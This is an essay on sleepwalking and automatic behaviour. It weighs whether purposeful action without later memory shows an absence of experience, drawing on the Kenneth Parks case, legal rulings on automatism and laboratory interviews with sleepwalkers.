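# Sleepwalking and Automatic Behaviour: Is Purposeful Action Evidence of Experience?

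## The argument from automatic behaviour, and three ways to explain a missing memory

Sleepwalking, or somnambulism, is a partial awakening from deep sleep in which a person gets up and does things, usually without remembering them the next day. In *Somnambulism*, Bharadwaj and Kumar (2007) described an ordinary case, an eight-year-old boy who would get out of bed between midnight and three in the morning. He would go to the toilet and urinate, recite pieces of conversation, or act out a scene from a television serial. His eyes were open, but he did not respond to his name. After five to seven minutes he went back to bed and continued sleeping, and he remembered nothing when he woke.

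The boy found the toilet and used it, which takes eyesight, balance and some kind of goal. But nobody could get through to him at the time, and he had no memory of it afterwards, so it is unclear whether he experienced any of it. Some scientists and philosophers take such cases as proof that people can act sensibly without experience. If they are right, sensible behaviour may be a weak reason for crediting any person or creature with experience. Their argument depends largely on why the memory is missing.

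### Terms

A person has an experience when there is something it is like for them at the time, as when they taste coffee or feel the ache of a stubbed toe. Philosophers also call this phenomenal consciousness. Information is access conscious when it is available to a person for reasoning, report and the control of action, whether or not they experience it. For example, a driver who sees that the tank is nearly empty can say so, work out how far the fuel will go and turn off at the next station. In waking life access and experience mostly go together, so it is easy to assume that whenever one is present, the other is too. One possible exception is the hum of a refrigerator that people notice only when it stops. They may have experienced the sound all along without being able to report it, but this is disputed.

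Behaviour is purposeful when it is organised towards a goal and adjusted to the surroundings. Reaching around a glass to pick up the cup behind it is purposeful, unlike a sneeze.

An automatism is an episode of organised behaviour during a disturbed state, usually followed by amnesia. Someone who gets up asleep, checks that the front door is locked and goes back to bed has had one; Baldini, Loddo and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Features and Pathophysiology of Disorders of Arousal in Adults*, list checking the lock among the night-time acts of their patients. Automatisms also occur in epilepsy, especially in the focal seizure with impaired consciousness, which starts in one part of the brain and disrupts responding or later recall. (Older papers say "complex partial seizure".)

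An automatic action, by contrast, is a practised action that an awake and aware person does with little attention. An example is locking your front door while thinking about a meeting, then being unable to remember having locked it. Writers often treat automatic action and automatism as the same thing. The Register (2006), for example, discussed driving and dancing alongside sleepwalking, which the neurobiologist Christof Koch regards as an extreme example of "zombie" behaviour, his term for action that bypasses consciousness. But the person locking the door clearly had experiences at the time, at least of the meeting, whereas it is in doubt whether a sleepwalker has any.

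### Sleep and incomplete awakening

Sleep researchers divide the night into rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the stage best known for vivid dreams, and non-REM sleep. Sodré, Wießner and colleagues (2023), in *Awake or Sleeping?*, divide non-REM sleep into the usual three stages: sleep onset (N1), light sleep (N2) and deep sleep (N3). During N3, an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, shows large, slow waves, so researchers also call this stage slow-wave sleep. According to *From macro to micro*, a review of slow-wave sleep, a sleeper is less likely to wake from it than from any other stage, which helps explain why incomplete awakenings cluster there.

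A disorder of arousal, or NREM parasomnia, is an incomplete awakening of this sort. It takes three main forms. In a confusional arousal, the sleeper looks around, sits up, speaks or handles things but stays in bed. A sleep terror usually begins with a scream and brings intense fear and agitation. In sleepwalking, the person gets up and may do complicated things. Baldini and colleagues regard all three as points on one spectrum, and many patients have more than one form.

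Their recordings covered 334 episodes in 45 patients, of which 80% began in slow-wave sleep and 72% fell in the first third of the night. Only 18 episodes involved getting out of bed and walking, although 39 of the patients said that they walked in their sleep. So researchers know about elaborate episodes mostly from descriptions by patients and their families, while the brain recordings mostly show people stirring or sitting up.

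Sodré and colleagues describe "local sleep", in which some regions of the brain are asleep while others are awake. Researchers treat a part of the cortex as asleep if slow waves persist there, even when the person is walking around.

Stallman and Kohler (2016), in *Prevalence of Sleepwalking*, pooled 51 studies with 100,490 participants and estimated that 5.0% of children and 1.5% of adults had walked in their sleep during the previous twelve months. Drugli, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) found higher rates in *Prevalence of different parasomnias in the general Norwegian population*, a survey of 1,002 adults conducted in September 2024. In that survey, 3.9% reported sleepwalking in the past three months and 18.5% at some time in their lives. However, only 19.8% of those invited took part, and people with parasomnias may have been more willing to respond.

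These numbers are all uncertain, partly because of the amnesia. Sleepwalkers who live alone may never find out that they sleepwalk, which Stallman and Kohler think is the most likely reason married adults report more sleepwalking than single ones. The Norwegian researchers had to ask people whether they had ever experienced sleepwalking "or been told" of it. Stallman and Kohler also found a risk of bias in every study they pooled.

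### The argument in steps

The argument from episodes like the boy's goes as follows.

1. The person acted purposefully.
2. The person had no experience while acting.
3. So purposeful behaviour can occur without experience.
4. So purposeful behaviour is poor evidence of experience.

Step 1 is usually the safest, though some cases support it better than others. *While You Were Sleepwalking* begins with a student whose wrestling coach was pressing him to gain weight. In his sleep he walked to the kitchen, took food from the fridge and pantry and ate it in bed, and in the morning he was puzzled to find it there. The story is second-hand, but it describes a goal, a route and a result. Scientific American's *Are Sleepwalking Killers Conscious?* recounts the more extreme case of Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who drove 14 miles and killed his mother-in-law. Specialists concluded that he was sleepwalking.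 Other acts fit their surroundings badly. One of Baldini and colleagues' patients looked for a fox inside a wardrobe, and the researchers call sleepwalkers' activities "semi-purposeful".

The claim that the person had no experience (step 2) is much less secure. It usually rests on the observations that the person remembers nothing and looked absent at the time. Writers often treat these as conclusive. Kannape, Perrig and colleagues (2017), in *Distinct locomotor control and awareness in awake sleepwalkers*, introduce sleepwalking as a condition "permitting complex actions to occur outside of consciousness", as though this were part of its description. Prospect's *Out of mind* treats a case of epilepsy similarly. A Mrs O'Grady attended a wedding and appears in the photographs but remembers nothing of the day, and the writer concludes that she was not there mentally, "at least not in full".

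The boy's absent look is weak evidence that he lacks experience. A person who does not answer to his name fails to take in, or to act on, one thing in the outside world, and a dreamer does the same while having plenty of experience. The boy's unresponsiveness is therefore better evidence about his access to his surroundings than about whether he is experiencing anything.

Amnesia is partly built into the diagnosis. *The Prevalence of Sexsomnia in a General Population Sample*, a survey of sexual behaviour during sleep, gives the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's criteria for NREM parasomnias, which include little or no associated thought or dream imagery, and partial or complete amnesia. Someone who remembers a night-time walk in full fits those criteria badly, so if most diagnosed sleepwalkers have amnesia, that is partly because of the definition. Even so, the amnesia is often incomplete.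 Of the 45 patients Baldini and colleagues interviewed, 35 said they could at least sometimes recall some mental activity after an episode. These patients came from a specialist clinic and were looking back over many years, so the figure is of little use for estimating how likely someone is to remember any single episode.

Researchers once had a further reason to accept step 2, which Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*. Reports of dream-like experiences during sleepwalking go back to the eighteenth century. In the 1960s, the first EEG recordings showed that sleepwalking begins in slow-wave sleep, which researchers then considered largely dreamless. Most of them set the old reports aside, and sleepwalking came to be called an "ambulatory automatism". Evidence of dreaming in non-REM sleep has since accumulated,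 so we can no longer infer that someone in deep sleep is having no experience.

Step 3 claims only that something is possible, so it follows if steps 1 and 2 are both true of even one episode. Such an episode would matter to anyone who wants to know what consciousness is for. Bayne (2011), in *The presence of consciousness in absence seizures*, hopes that studying epilepsy will help show which kinds of behaviour and thinking go with consciousness.

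Step 4 needs a further premise about frequency, roughly that purposeful behaviour is almost as probable without experience as with it. Otherwise, such behaviour could still be good evidence of experience, just as smoke is good evidence of fire even though concert machines also produce it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if experience is present than if it is absent. A few genuine cases of action without experience would lower that ratio, perhaps only a little.

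This stems from a disagreement over what counts as a marker of consciousness, an observable fact that makes it more likely that a creature has experience. *The neuroethics of agency* (Azevedo and Andrade, 2021) describes two positions that Bayne contrasts: that introspective reports are the only legitimate markers, and that agency is a better marker. The sleeping boy is a difficult case for both positions because he shows agency but gives no report.

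### Three readings of the same amnesia

Suppose that a person's amnesia is genuine and complete by morning. It still has at least three possible explanations.

On the no-experience reading, the boy's brain guided him to the toilet and back without him experiencing anything, so he has nothing to remember.

On the lost-memory reading, he had experiences, perhaps of a bright light and a cold floor, but his brain did not store them or he cannot recall them. Dreams are a familiar parallel. Memories of dreams fade very fast, as Cataldi and colleagues point out, and few people would take remembering no dreams as proof that they had none.

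On the unmonitored reading, the boy experienced his surroundings but did not notice that he was acting. He might have been absorbed in the scene from the television serial while he walked about the room. He would then honestly deny having got up, but might have a good deal to say if asked what was going through his mind. If this reading is right, some apparent amnesia comes from asking people only about what they did.

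The correct explanation could differ from night to night in the same person, and a single episode could begin without any experience and turn into a dream. The table lists what we would expect to observe in an episode under each explanation.

| Observation | No-experience reading | Lost-memory reading | Unmonitored reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report within seconds | Nothing was going on | A scene, or a sense that there was one | Sights, sounds or thoughts, but no knowledge of having moved |
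| Memory at longer delays | Blank throughout | Fades between the first seconds and the morning, or returns in part with cues | Surroundings may come back; the person's own acts do not |
| Brain recordings | Regions that go with reported experience still asleep | Those regions active, regions needed for memory asleep | Regions for perception active, regions for monitoring one's own actions asleep |
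| Response to new facts | Mostly habit, with little adjustment | Can adjust to something new | Can adjust to something new |

In practice, each of these observations is more ambiguous than its row in the table. An immediate report is what a person says about experience when asked within seconds of an episode, and it depends heavily on the question. The interviewer has to separate "nothing was going through my mind" from "something was, but it has gone". Cataldi and colleagues drew this distinction when they interviewed sleepwalkers in the laboratory, as did Valomon, De Cuntis and colleagues (2026) more recently in *High-density EEG signature of NREM sleep parasomnia episodes*. Even then, a report of nothing fits both the no-experience reading and an experience that faded before the question came. A confused person who wakes sitting up with a racing heart may also invent a story to make sense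 of it, and some researchers have doubted for this kind of reason that sleepwalkers recall real dreams.

Questioning people repeatedly, at several delays after an episode, is most useful for testing the explanation that they had an experience and forgot it. If people describe a scene ten seconds after an episode but deny experiencing anything when asked at breakfast, the later denial is not good evidence that they experienced nothing during the night. If they report nothing at any delay, the result is harder to interpret, because extremely fast forgetting would produce the same reports as no experience.

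Brain recordings can cover episodes that the person can't usefully describe afterwards. If the regions that usually accompany reported experience were awake while the hippocampus, a structure needed for forming new memories, was still asleep, the more likely explanation would be that the person had an experience but didn't remember it. But researchers identified those regions by comparing recordings with people's reports, so any systematic error in the reports also affects how researchers interpret the recordings.

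An old case history, also called *Somnambulism*, contains a good example of behaviour that tracks new facts. When reminded of bedtime, its subject, Jane C. Rider, would object that it was daytime, and she often believed she was in a different room. One night, after she had gone to sleep, somebody closed a door that usually stood open and fastened it by laying a knife blade over the latch. She rushed out of her room, reached for the knife before she came to the door, threw it on the floor and demanded to know why anyone wished to fasten her in.

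This is one observer's anecdote, with no recording of Rider's brain activity. If it is accurate, her behaviour is hard to explain as habit, because on most nights there was no knife. She picked up a new fact, acted on it and complained about it, so she had at least some access to her surroundings, but that does not establish that she experienced them. A defender of the no-experience reading can accept every detail and count the episode as a more impressive case of purposeful behaviour without experience. Using the episode against that reading requires independent reasons to think that people seldom respond so flexibly to something new without experiencing it.

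## Kenneth Parks, who drove to a house and killed while apparently asleep

If Kenneth Parks's doctors were right, he put on his shoes, drove 23 kilometres and attacked two people before he was properly awake. This is a much longer series of actions than pulling a knife from a door latch, as Jane Rider did, and it would make his case one of the most striking examples of purposeful behaviour during sleep. It could still be a poor example of behaviour without experience, and the courts that dealt with him never had to decide whether he experienced anything.

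### The night of the killing

In May 1987 Parks was 23 and lived near Toronto. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Parks* (1992), he had lost money on horse races and stolen about $30,000 from his employer, who found out and fired him. On Sunday 24 May he was due to discuss his problems over supper at the home of his wife's parents, Barbara and Denis Woods. He got on well with both of them, and his mother-in-law called him the "gentle giant".

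*Homicidal Somnambulism* (Broughton, Billings and colleagues, 1994) gives the most detailed account of the night. Parks had not slept on Friday. He played rugby for about two hours on Saturday and fell asleep on his couch at around 1:30 on Sunday morning, after his wife had gone to bed.

Nobody gave an eyewitness account of what happened next, so the police had to reconstruct it. Parks put on his shoes and jacket, left without locking the door, which he was normally careful to lock, and drove to his parents-in-law's house. Edwardh (2004), one of his defence lawyers, adds in *Sleepwalking as Non-Insane Automatism* that he was carrying a tyre iron and let himself in with his key.

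Witnesses described what happened next. Denis Woods woke with hands around his neck, called to his wife for help and passed out. Upstairs, the couple's children woke to a woman's screams, then heard grunting like an animal's and footsteps coming quickly up the stairs. They shut themselves in a bedroom and escaped through the window once the footsteps had gone back down. Parks had killed Barbara Woods, stabbing her five times and fracturing her skull with a blunt instrument.

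He then drove to a nearby police station. Broughton and colleagues say he arrived at 4:15, while Edwardh says 4:45. Crying, shaking and dripping blood, he told the staff he had just killed two people. He had cut through tendons in both hands, but he later said he felt no pain until he had been at the station for several minutes.

In at least seven interviews, Parks gave a consistent account of what he remembered. His first memory after falling asleep was of his mother-in-law's face, which looked frightened, with the mouth and eyes open. He remembered only fragments of what followed. He remembered hearing the children yell, and calling "kids, kids" from the top of the stairs to reassure them. He also remembered his car lurching forwards, and noticing a knife in his hands and shaking it onto the floor. He could not remember going up or down the stairs, or which of the two main routes he took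 to the police station.

### How the doctors arrived at sleepwalking

A trainee psychiatrist at the hospital first thought that Parks had psychogenic amnesia, a loss of memory with a psychological cause. A neurologist then found no sign of epilepsy or brain disease. Four psychiatrists found depression and anxiety but no psychosis, and no history of dissociative states, in which people lose touch with their memories or identity. The team considered a sleep disorder only after this. The sleep specialist, Roger Broughton, was sceptical at first, and he and others repeatedly tried, without success, to lead Parks into statements that would not fit sleepwalking.

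There was also positive evidence of sleepwalking. Parks had done so since early childhood, and one of his brothers once caught him by the leg as he was about to go out of a window. Sleepwalking, sleep terrors and bedwetting were very common in his family. Two cellmates described him sitting up in bed with his eyes open, mumbling and not responding to questions.

Eight months after the killing, Broughton's team recorded two nights of Parks's sleep in the detention centre. He had a lot of deep sleep, although he was taking a sedative that suppresses it. On the first night he went straight from deep sleep to full wakefulness five times, which normal sleepers seldom do more than once or twice. Sleepwalkers often show this pattern on nights when they stay in bed, as Parks did on both. The recordings therefore support the view that he was prone to sleepwalking. They can't show what state he was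 in on 24 May, and Broughton and colleagues accept that formal proof is impossible in a case like this.

The diagnosis also faced little opposition. The prosecution had its own experts in court but chose not to call them, so no medical witness contradicted the defence. All five doctors who testified for the defence co-wrote the case report, as did two of Parks's lawyers.

The attack itself is a further reason for doubt. Scientific American's *What Sleep Crime Tells Us About Consciousness* cites Michel Cramer Bornemann, a sleep specialist who has worked for both prosecutors and defendants. In his experience, sleepwalkers usually attack someone lying next to them or trying to wake them, and the violence is usually brief and without motive. He concluded that one of his own patients, a confirmed sleepwalker, had probably been awake when he killed his wife. The man had been sleeping in another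 room, had quarrelled with her that day, and had used a hammer, a knife and his hands. Parks started out 23 kilometres away, and he too strangled, stabbed and used a blunt weapon.

The article nevertheless treats Parks as fitting the rule, because he attacked his relatives "only after they tried to wake him". But according to the judgment, both victims were asleep in bed, and Denis Woods remembered waking to find hands already around his neck. Broughton and colleagues suspect that somebody found Parks wandering around the house and got in his way, but they say they have no evidence for or against this.

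*The parasomnia defense in sleep-related homicide* (2024) reviewed fifteen cases of homicide or attempted homicide and found that objective sleep data and important crime scene details were often missing. The reviewers still thought most of the cases probably involved disorders of arousal.

Sleepwalking seems the most plausible explanation for Parks too. Nobody found a motive, he had no history of violence, and he went straight to the police with his hands cut to the bone. But if the trainee psychiatrist was right, he may have been awake during the drive and lost the memory later, in which case his behaviour is not evidence of what people can do while asleep.

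### What the drive required

The 23-kilometre drive usually took 10 to 15 minutes. Edwardh says most of it was on a superhighway, and Broughton and colleagues count at most three traffic lights, depending on the route. Parks was driving in the middle of the night to a house he knew well, so the drive was probably about as easy as one of that length can be.

Even so, he had to keep the car in its lane, follow the bends and avoid any other traffic. He must have been using his vision to steer rather than repeating a stored sequence of movements, because a driver who exactly copied the hand movements of an earlier trip would soon leave the road.

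Practised routine can include this kind of guidance, though. An experienced driver has learned to respond to what he sees, such as by braking at a red light or correcting the wheel when the car drifts. Levy and Bayne (2004), in *Doing without deliberation*, propose that when consciousness is absent, "over-learned scripts" and fairly self-contained action routines guide behaviour. Each routine then responds to the information it needs, but the person's other beliefs, plans and values cannot stop it. If Parks had been fully awake on the highway, he would presumably have wondered where he was going and why, and turned around.

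Broughton and colleagues mention another driver whose behaviour fits this account. He had pulled over to sleep, and about an hour later he started the car and drove along the wrong side of the road with a "fixed, blank expression". He could operate the car, but he didn't change course when other drivers honked at him, and he kept going until he hit a car head-on, killing three people.

We don't know whether anything tested Parks in the same way. The lights may all have been green and the road almost empty. If so, his drive is weaker evidence of flexible behaviour than Rider's encounter with the knife, even though it was much longer and more dangerous.

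Scripts explain other parts of the night less well. Parks habitually locked the front door, but that night he didn't. He also could not have had a practised routine for strangling and stabbing people. Bornemann thinks violence of this sort arises because the midbrain can produce simple inborn patterns of behaviour, including attack, and the prefrontal cortex, which normally restrains them, is much less active in non-REM sleep. Parks may have driven out of habit and attacked for this other reason, but then scripts would explain only the drive.

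Levy and Bayne's account concerns access consciousness, here meaning which information could reach Parks's plans and values. It could be true whether or not he experienced the road and the headlights. They leave open whether people in these states are completely unconscious or only conscious of less than usual. They also suggest that the state may resemble non-REM dreaming, in which case the person would be having experiences.

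### What Parks may have experienced

At the trial, Frank Ervin, a neurologist and psychiatrist, gave the most direct argument that Parks experienced nothing. He testified that during slow-wave sleep the cortex is "effectively in coma", while older structures deep in the brain control moving about and responding to stimuli. But nobody had recorded Parks's cortex during the attack, so Ervin was reasoning from deep sleep in general. Scientific American has since reported that recordings from other sleepwalkers show some regions of the cortex active as if awake while other regions are still asleep.

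The remaining evidence is Parks's memory, and he remembered nothing of the first drive. In his case, this is particularly weak evidence that he experienced nothing, because he rarely remembered dreams either. On the second night in the detention centre, Broughton's team woke him once from REM sleep. He was fully alert immediately but reported no dream or other mental activity. If he could wake from REM sleep with nothing to report, we should expect him to have little to report after sleepwalking, whether or not he had experienced anything.

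Parks remembered a few moments of his drive to the police station but not the route. Broughton and colleagues say he may have drifted in and out of full awareness, or he may have been in a partial sleep from which he could recall only the more intense experiences. If the second explanation is right, he had experiences on that drive that he later could not recall. The same could equally be true of the drive to the house, when nothing very intense need have happened.

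Parks may also have remembered more that night than he did later. Edwardh reports that at the hospital he was muttering to himself, and said "I had a dream" and that he had choked his victims. In later interviews he remembered neither a dream nor the struggle with his father-in-law. Edwardh attributes the first remark to Parks thinking he might still be in a nightmare and about to wake from it. The remark about choking is harder to explain. If he still remembered the choking at the hospital and forgot it later, that would fit with his having experienced the attack. But he could have overheard the police talking about Denis Woods's injuries, or guessed.

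One of Parks's few clear memories may have been wrong. He recalled saying "kids, kids", but the children reported hearing only animal noises. They were frightened and behind a closed door, so they may have misheard. If they heard correctly, Parks was having experiences on the stairs but was mistaken about what he was doing, which is close to the unmonitored reading.

The best evidence that Parks lacked some kind of experience is that he remembered no pain from the severed tendons in his hands, though he remembered seeing the knife he was holding while he was in the car. He probably felt no pain at that moment, since he is unlikely to have forgotten severe pain in his hands while remembering what was in them. But pain is only one kind of experience, and he was having others at the time.

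Another case shows how much a sleepwalker could be experiencing while driving. Schenck and Mahowald (1995), in *A Polysomnographically Documented Case of Adult Somnambulism With Long-Distance Automobile Driving*, describe a man who, at 25, jumped out of bed believing that someone was in the house and about to attack him. He ran out through a screen door in his pyjamas, drove 8 kilometres to his parents' home without an accident and pounded on their door until they woke. He remembered being aware during the drive only that he was going to his parents to escape an intruder. Another time, his wife woke him by screaming because his hands were around her neck. He told her he had dreamed that somebody was strangling her and that he was trying to pull the attacker's hands off.

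Schenck and Mahowald's sleep laboratory later recorded him shouting and throwing punches during deep sleep, so his diagnosis is more secure than Parks's. But he was 43 when they saw him, and he was recalling a drive from 18 years earlier, so he may have added to the memory. If it is roughly accurate, he drove somewhere familiar, apparently without trouble, while living through an imaginary emergency, and he might have looked just like Parks to an observer.

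That means driving a familiar route while asleep is compatible with experience, so Parks's drive can't count as evidence that he had none. But it doesn't show that he was dreaming too. Only a minority of the attackers in the 2024 review reported dream-like experiences, and Parks reported none apart from that one remark at the hospital.

### What an acquittal for automatism establishes

In May 1988 a jury acquitted Parks of murder, and the judge then acquitted him of attempted murder. These verdicts do not amount to an official finding that he was unconscious, because "automatism" has a particular meaning in law. The Supreme Court of Canada quotes the English judge Lord Denning, for whom an involuntary act includes one "done by a person who is not conscious of what he is doing". Someone could fit that description because he is experiencing nothing, or because he is experiencing something else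 and has no idea that he is in a real room with a real person in front of him.

Once there is proper evidence of automatism, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused acted voluntarily, so a jury should acquit even if it thinks sleepwalking is only a realistic possibility.

When Parks's case reached the Supreme Court, the main question was whether sleepwalking is a "disease of the mind", which would have led to a verdict of insanity instead of a full acquittal. The judges upheld the acquittal. In the English case of *R v Burgess*, a man had hit a friend over the head with a video recorder, apparently while sleepwalking, and the courts treated this as insanity after a doctor described his condition as pathological. The outcomes differed because of the medical evidence about illness and future danger, and neither depended on what either man had experienced.

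*R v Cogdon*, a 1950 case from Victoria, Australia, is a more direct example. Mrs Cogdon adored her 19-year-old daughter, Pat, according to her husband. She once had a nightmare that spiders had invaded the house, and she went into Pat's room and woke her by trying to brush them off Pat's face. On a later night, according to Mrs Cogdon, she saw Korean soldiers attacking Pat. She fetched an axe, struck at the soldiers and killed Pat. She said in her defence that she had been sleepwalking, and the jury found her not guilty.

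Nobody can check whether she saw soldiers, and she had an obvious reason to tell a story that would explain what she had done. Drugs may also have played a part, since Broughton and colleagues link a case that is almost certainly hers to a sleeping medicine. But the legal point doesn't depend on her honesty. A jury that believed her completely would have concluded that she had a vivid and terrifying experience, and it could still have acquitted her because she did not know she was attacking her daughter. An acquittal for automatism is therefore no evidence that the person experienced nothing.

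Her behaviour was also purposeful from her point of view. She wanted to protect her daughter, so she got a weapon and used it on the people she thought were the attackers. If her account is true, her experience, though false, helps explain what she did. An observer who saw only a blank-faced woman with an axe could easily have concluded that she was experiencing nothing.

### Why automatisms excuse people and automatic actions often do not

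If sleepwalkers can have experiences, the lack of experience can't be the general reason for excusing them. Levy and Bayne look for a better reason by comparing automatisms with ordinary automatic actions. In one example, Neil sees someone drop a fifty-dollar bill and pockets it before he has time to think. In another, Tim swerves into an embankment to avoid a child. Neither man deliberates, but most people would blame Neil and praise Tim. Levy and Bayne therefore have to explain why we don't blame Parks.

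A lack of deliberation can't be the answer, since Neil and Tim didn't deliberate either. Levy and Bayne accept that in some cases people are responsible for the habits they have allowed themselves to form, but a reaction like Tim's may be inborn, and we still give him credit for it.

Parks's violence was completely unlike him, so perhaps it tells us nothing about the sort of person he is. But Levy and Bayne think we would excuse what he did while asleep even if he had been a violent man. In their view, acting out of character matters mainly as a sign that the person lacked control.

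They therefore settle on control as the main difference. A driver on a familiar road may pay no attention to her steering, but if something unexpected happens, she immediately becomes aware of what she is doing and can take over. They argue that a person in an automatism cannot take over in this way. An obstacle leaves the person confused, and the routines continue unchecked by the person's values.

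The evidence for this difference is too weak to support the argument. Levy and Bayne rely on Broughton and colleagues, who describe sleepwalking as "essentially preprogrammed" and suggest that sleepwalkers become aggressive when something frustrates them. In Parks's case that suggestion is a guess, with no evidence for or against it. Rider dealt quite sensibly with an obstacle on her way out of her room, and Schenck and Mahowald's patient eventually woke when his wife screamed. Sleepwalkers probably find it much harder than absent-minded drivers to regain control, but the difference seems to be one of degree.

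Still, control explains the verdicts better than experience does. By her own account, Mrs Cogdon was experiencing a great deal while she swung the axe, but she did not know she was hitting her daughter. She loved her daughter and would have stopped if she had known.

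## Sleepwalkers questioned and recorded in the laboratory

Researchers in a sleep laboratory can record a sleepwalker's brain before and during an episode and question the person within seconds. Nobody recorded Kenneth Parks's brain on the night of the killing, and nobody could ask what he was experiencing until he reached the police station. Laboratory episodes are far milder than his, but they offer a much better chance of telling a person who experienced nothing from one who has forgotten the experience.

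### Why researchers called sleepwalking an automatism

Recordings in the 1960s showed that sleepwalking arises from slow-wave sleep. Researchers had recently discovered REM sleep and linked it with dreaming, and slow-wave sleep seemed to be the opposite of REM sleep, which helps explain why they took sleepwalking to be an unconscious automatism. According to Cataldi and colleagues, researchers later acknowledged some patients' "apparent dream recall", and further reports from patients gradually weakened that view.

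In 1974 Fisher and colleagues questioned patients immediately after sleep terrors. The patients described a vivid experience after 58% of the episodes and had a vague memory after another 7%. They often described only a single scene or thought. Someone who wakes up screaming from a sleep terror may well have more to report than a sleepwalker.

In *Dreamlike mentations during sleepwalking and sleep terrors in adults* (2009), Oudiette and colleagues interviewed 38 people whose doctors had referred them to a hospital for severe sleepwalking or sleep terrors. Of these patients, 71% could remember at least one dream-like experience from an episode. Nearly all of the experiences were a single visual scene, and most were frightening. Longe, Omodan and colleagues (2022), in *Non-REM parasomnias*, list some of them, including being locked in a box, breaking a vial that contained a lethal virus, and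 being threatened by a Chinese dragon.

The 71% is a proportion of patients, not of episodes, so a man who had sleepwalked five hundred times and dreamed once would count towards it. Pooling such studies doesn't solve this. Longe and colleagues reviewed 16 papers covering 195 patients, of whom 115 reported something dream-like, but they included only papers that described the content of dreams. They recommended collecting reports immediately after episodes.

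The older view still appears in some medical writing. *Adult NREM Parasomnias*, a 2018 review, describes the episodes as abnormal night-time behaviour "with the absence of conscious awareness".

### Questions over an intercom

Cataldi and colleagues recruited 22 people with disorders of arousal, aged 18 to 36. Each wore a cap with 256 electrodes, on a cable long enough to let them get out of bed and move around the room. They spent one ordinary night in the laboratory. Later they slept there during the day after 25 hours awake, because sleep loss makes episodes more frequent and more complex. In this second session, the researchers waited for five minutes of stable slow-wave sleep and then played a three-second tone. They repeated it every minute, a little louder each time, until it set off an episode or woke the person fully.

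An experimenter watched by video, let each episode finish, and then called the person's name over an intercom. The experimenter mainly asked what the person had been experiencing just before hearing their name. People who described nothing then had to say whether they had experienced something they couldn't recall or had experienced nothing.

Many ordinary awakenings look somewhat like confusional arousals, so three experts independently watched the videos without seeing the EEG. All three agreed on 75 of the 102 possible episodes, and 48 of those 75 had started without a tone. Half of the 75 lasted 22 seconds or less, and the longest lasted less than two minutes. People typically opened their eyes suddenly and looked around with a puzzled expression, and they spoke in more than half of the episodes. In some of the longer ones, they searched through the sheets, gave a military salute, or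 held a conversation with nobody, pausing as if to listen to the replies.

The experimenters interviewed people after 57 of these episodes. In the other cases, they did not recognise the episode while it was happening, or the person fell asleep again too quickly.

People described an experience after 32 of the 57 episodes (56%). After another 14 (25%), they said they had experienced something but couldn't recall what. After the other 11 (19%), they said they had experienced nothing. The answers also varied within individuals, so sleepwalkers shouldn't be sorted into those who have experiences and those who don't.

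The question about forgotten experiences makes a big difference to these results. If the experimenters had asked only what people remembered, they would have had 25 episodes with nothing recalled, and could easily have counted them all as episodes without experience. In 14 of the 25, the person said that they had experienced something but could not recall what it was. The experimenters asked within seconds of the episode, whereas most sleepwalkers first hear about theirs the next morning.

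Most of the experiences people described were strange scenes in which they had to prevent or escape danger. They were saving ladybirds, for instance, or looking for a baby daughter who had fallen off the bed. Other experiences were more ordinary, such as going to an appointment with a therapist. Five consisted only of isolated images, such as cookies or green pastures, and two were thoughts about things like taxes and bills.

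The experts also compared each report with the video. They found a clear match in 15 of the 32 cases, a partial match in four and no connection in 11. In the other two, the report was incompatible with what the person had done. One woman remembered hearing a sound in the middle of a conversation and turning around quickly, but she had not turned around.

A match between a report and a video makes it more likely that the person had the experience during the episode and that it influenced what they did. But the experts knew what each person had said when they looked for a match, and many of the reports involved danger, which could fit almost any video of somebody looking startled. A stricter test would pair some reports with the wrong videos and measure how often experts still found a match.

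### Speaking and looking frightened with nothing to report

The 11 episodes after which people denied any experience are the best candidates in this study for behaviour without experience. People spoke in nine of these episodes, looked fearful in four, and showed some sign of surprise, such as a startled movement or a perplexed look, in all but one. After five of the episodes, people said they weren't aware of having done anything. One man said he had only turned over in bed, when he had actually sat up looking frightened.

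Anyone watching that man would probably have assumed he felt afraid. Cataldi and colleagues explain such behaviour as a stereotyped burst of activity in the brain's arousal systems, which can occur with or without experience. As evidence, they report that people looked surprised just as often without a sound as with one, and that the opening seconds of an episode were much the same in everybody. If this is right, a startled face at the start of an episode is weak evidence of fear.

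However, little of the behaviour in these episodes was purposeful. A startle is closer to a reflex, and looking around is a response to something but doesn't require much of a goal. Speech is better evidence of purpose, but it could have been anything from a mumble to a sentence. The episodes without reported experience also lasted only 19 seconds on average, compared with 37 seconds for those in which the person's behaviour clearly matched the experience they described. So people were generally more likely to report an experience when they had done more.

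Experience and complicated behaviour might go together because people act out what they are experiencing. But a longer episode also gives a dream more time to develop, and the person may be more awake by the end and so better at remembering. We can't tell from the durations which explanation is correct.

### What the brain was doing before people moved

To compare the episodes, Cataldi and colleagues measured the strength of slow waves and of fast waves, which are more typical of an active cortex. Weaker slow waves and stronger fast waves suggest that a region is closer to being awake. They examined the 20 seconds of sleep before the person moved and the period from 4 to 20 seconds after the movement began. They left out the first 4 seconds because movement disturbs the recording.

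| Comparison | Before movement | After movement began |
|---|---|---|
| Described experience, compared with no experience | Weaker slow waves and stronger fast waves at the back of the cortex | Weaker slow waves at the back of the cortex, mainly on the left |
| Experience with forgotten content, compared with no experience | A similar difference at the back of the cortex, but statistically weaker | No clear difference |
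| Described experience, compared with forgotten content | Weaker slow waves and stronger fast waves near the right hippocampus | Weaker slow waves across parts of the frontal and parietal cortex |

The comparison in the middle row is the most important for the dispute about amnesia. Neither group could describe anything, but when people said they had forgotten an experience, the back of the cortex had been more active before they moved, much as it was in people who could describe one. If the groups differed only in how they chose to answer the question, there would be no obvious reason for this earlier difference in their brains.

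The last row may explain why people forgot the content of some episodes. The hippocampus, which is needed to form new memories, appears to have been more deeply asleep before those episodes. Together, these comparisons suggest that having an experience and remembering it depend partly on different brain regions. If so, the lost-memory reading would be correct for some episodes and the no-experience reading for others, even among people who looked equally blank.

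This is the most direct evidence available for separating the two readings in sleepwalkers, but there isn't much of it. The forgotten experiences came from eight people and the denials from seven. The paper gives the number of forgotten experiences as 14 in its text but 17 in a figure caption. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance, because their earlier work had led them to expect these results.

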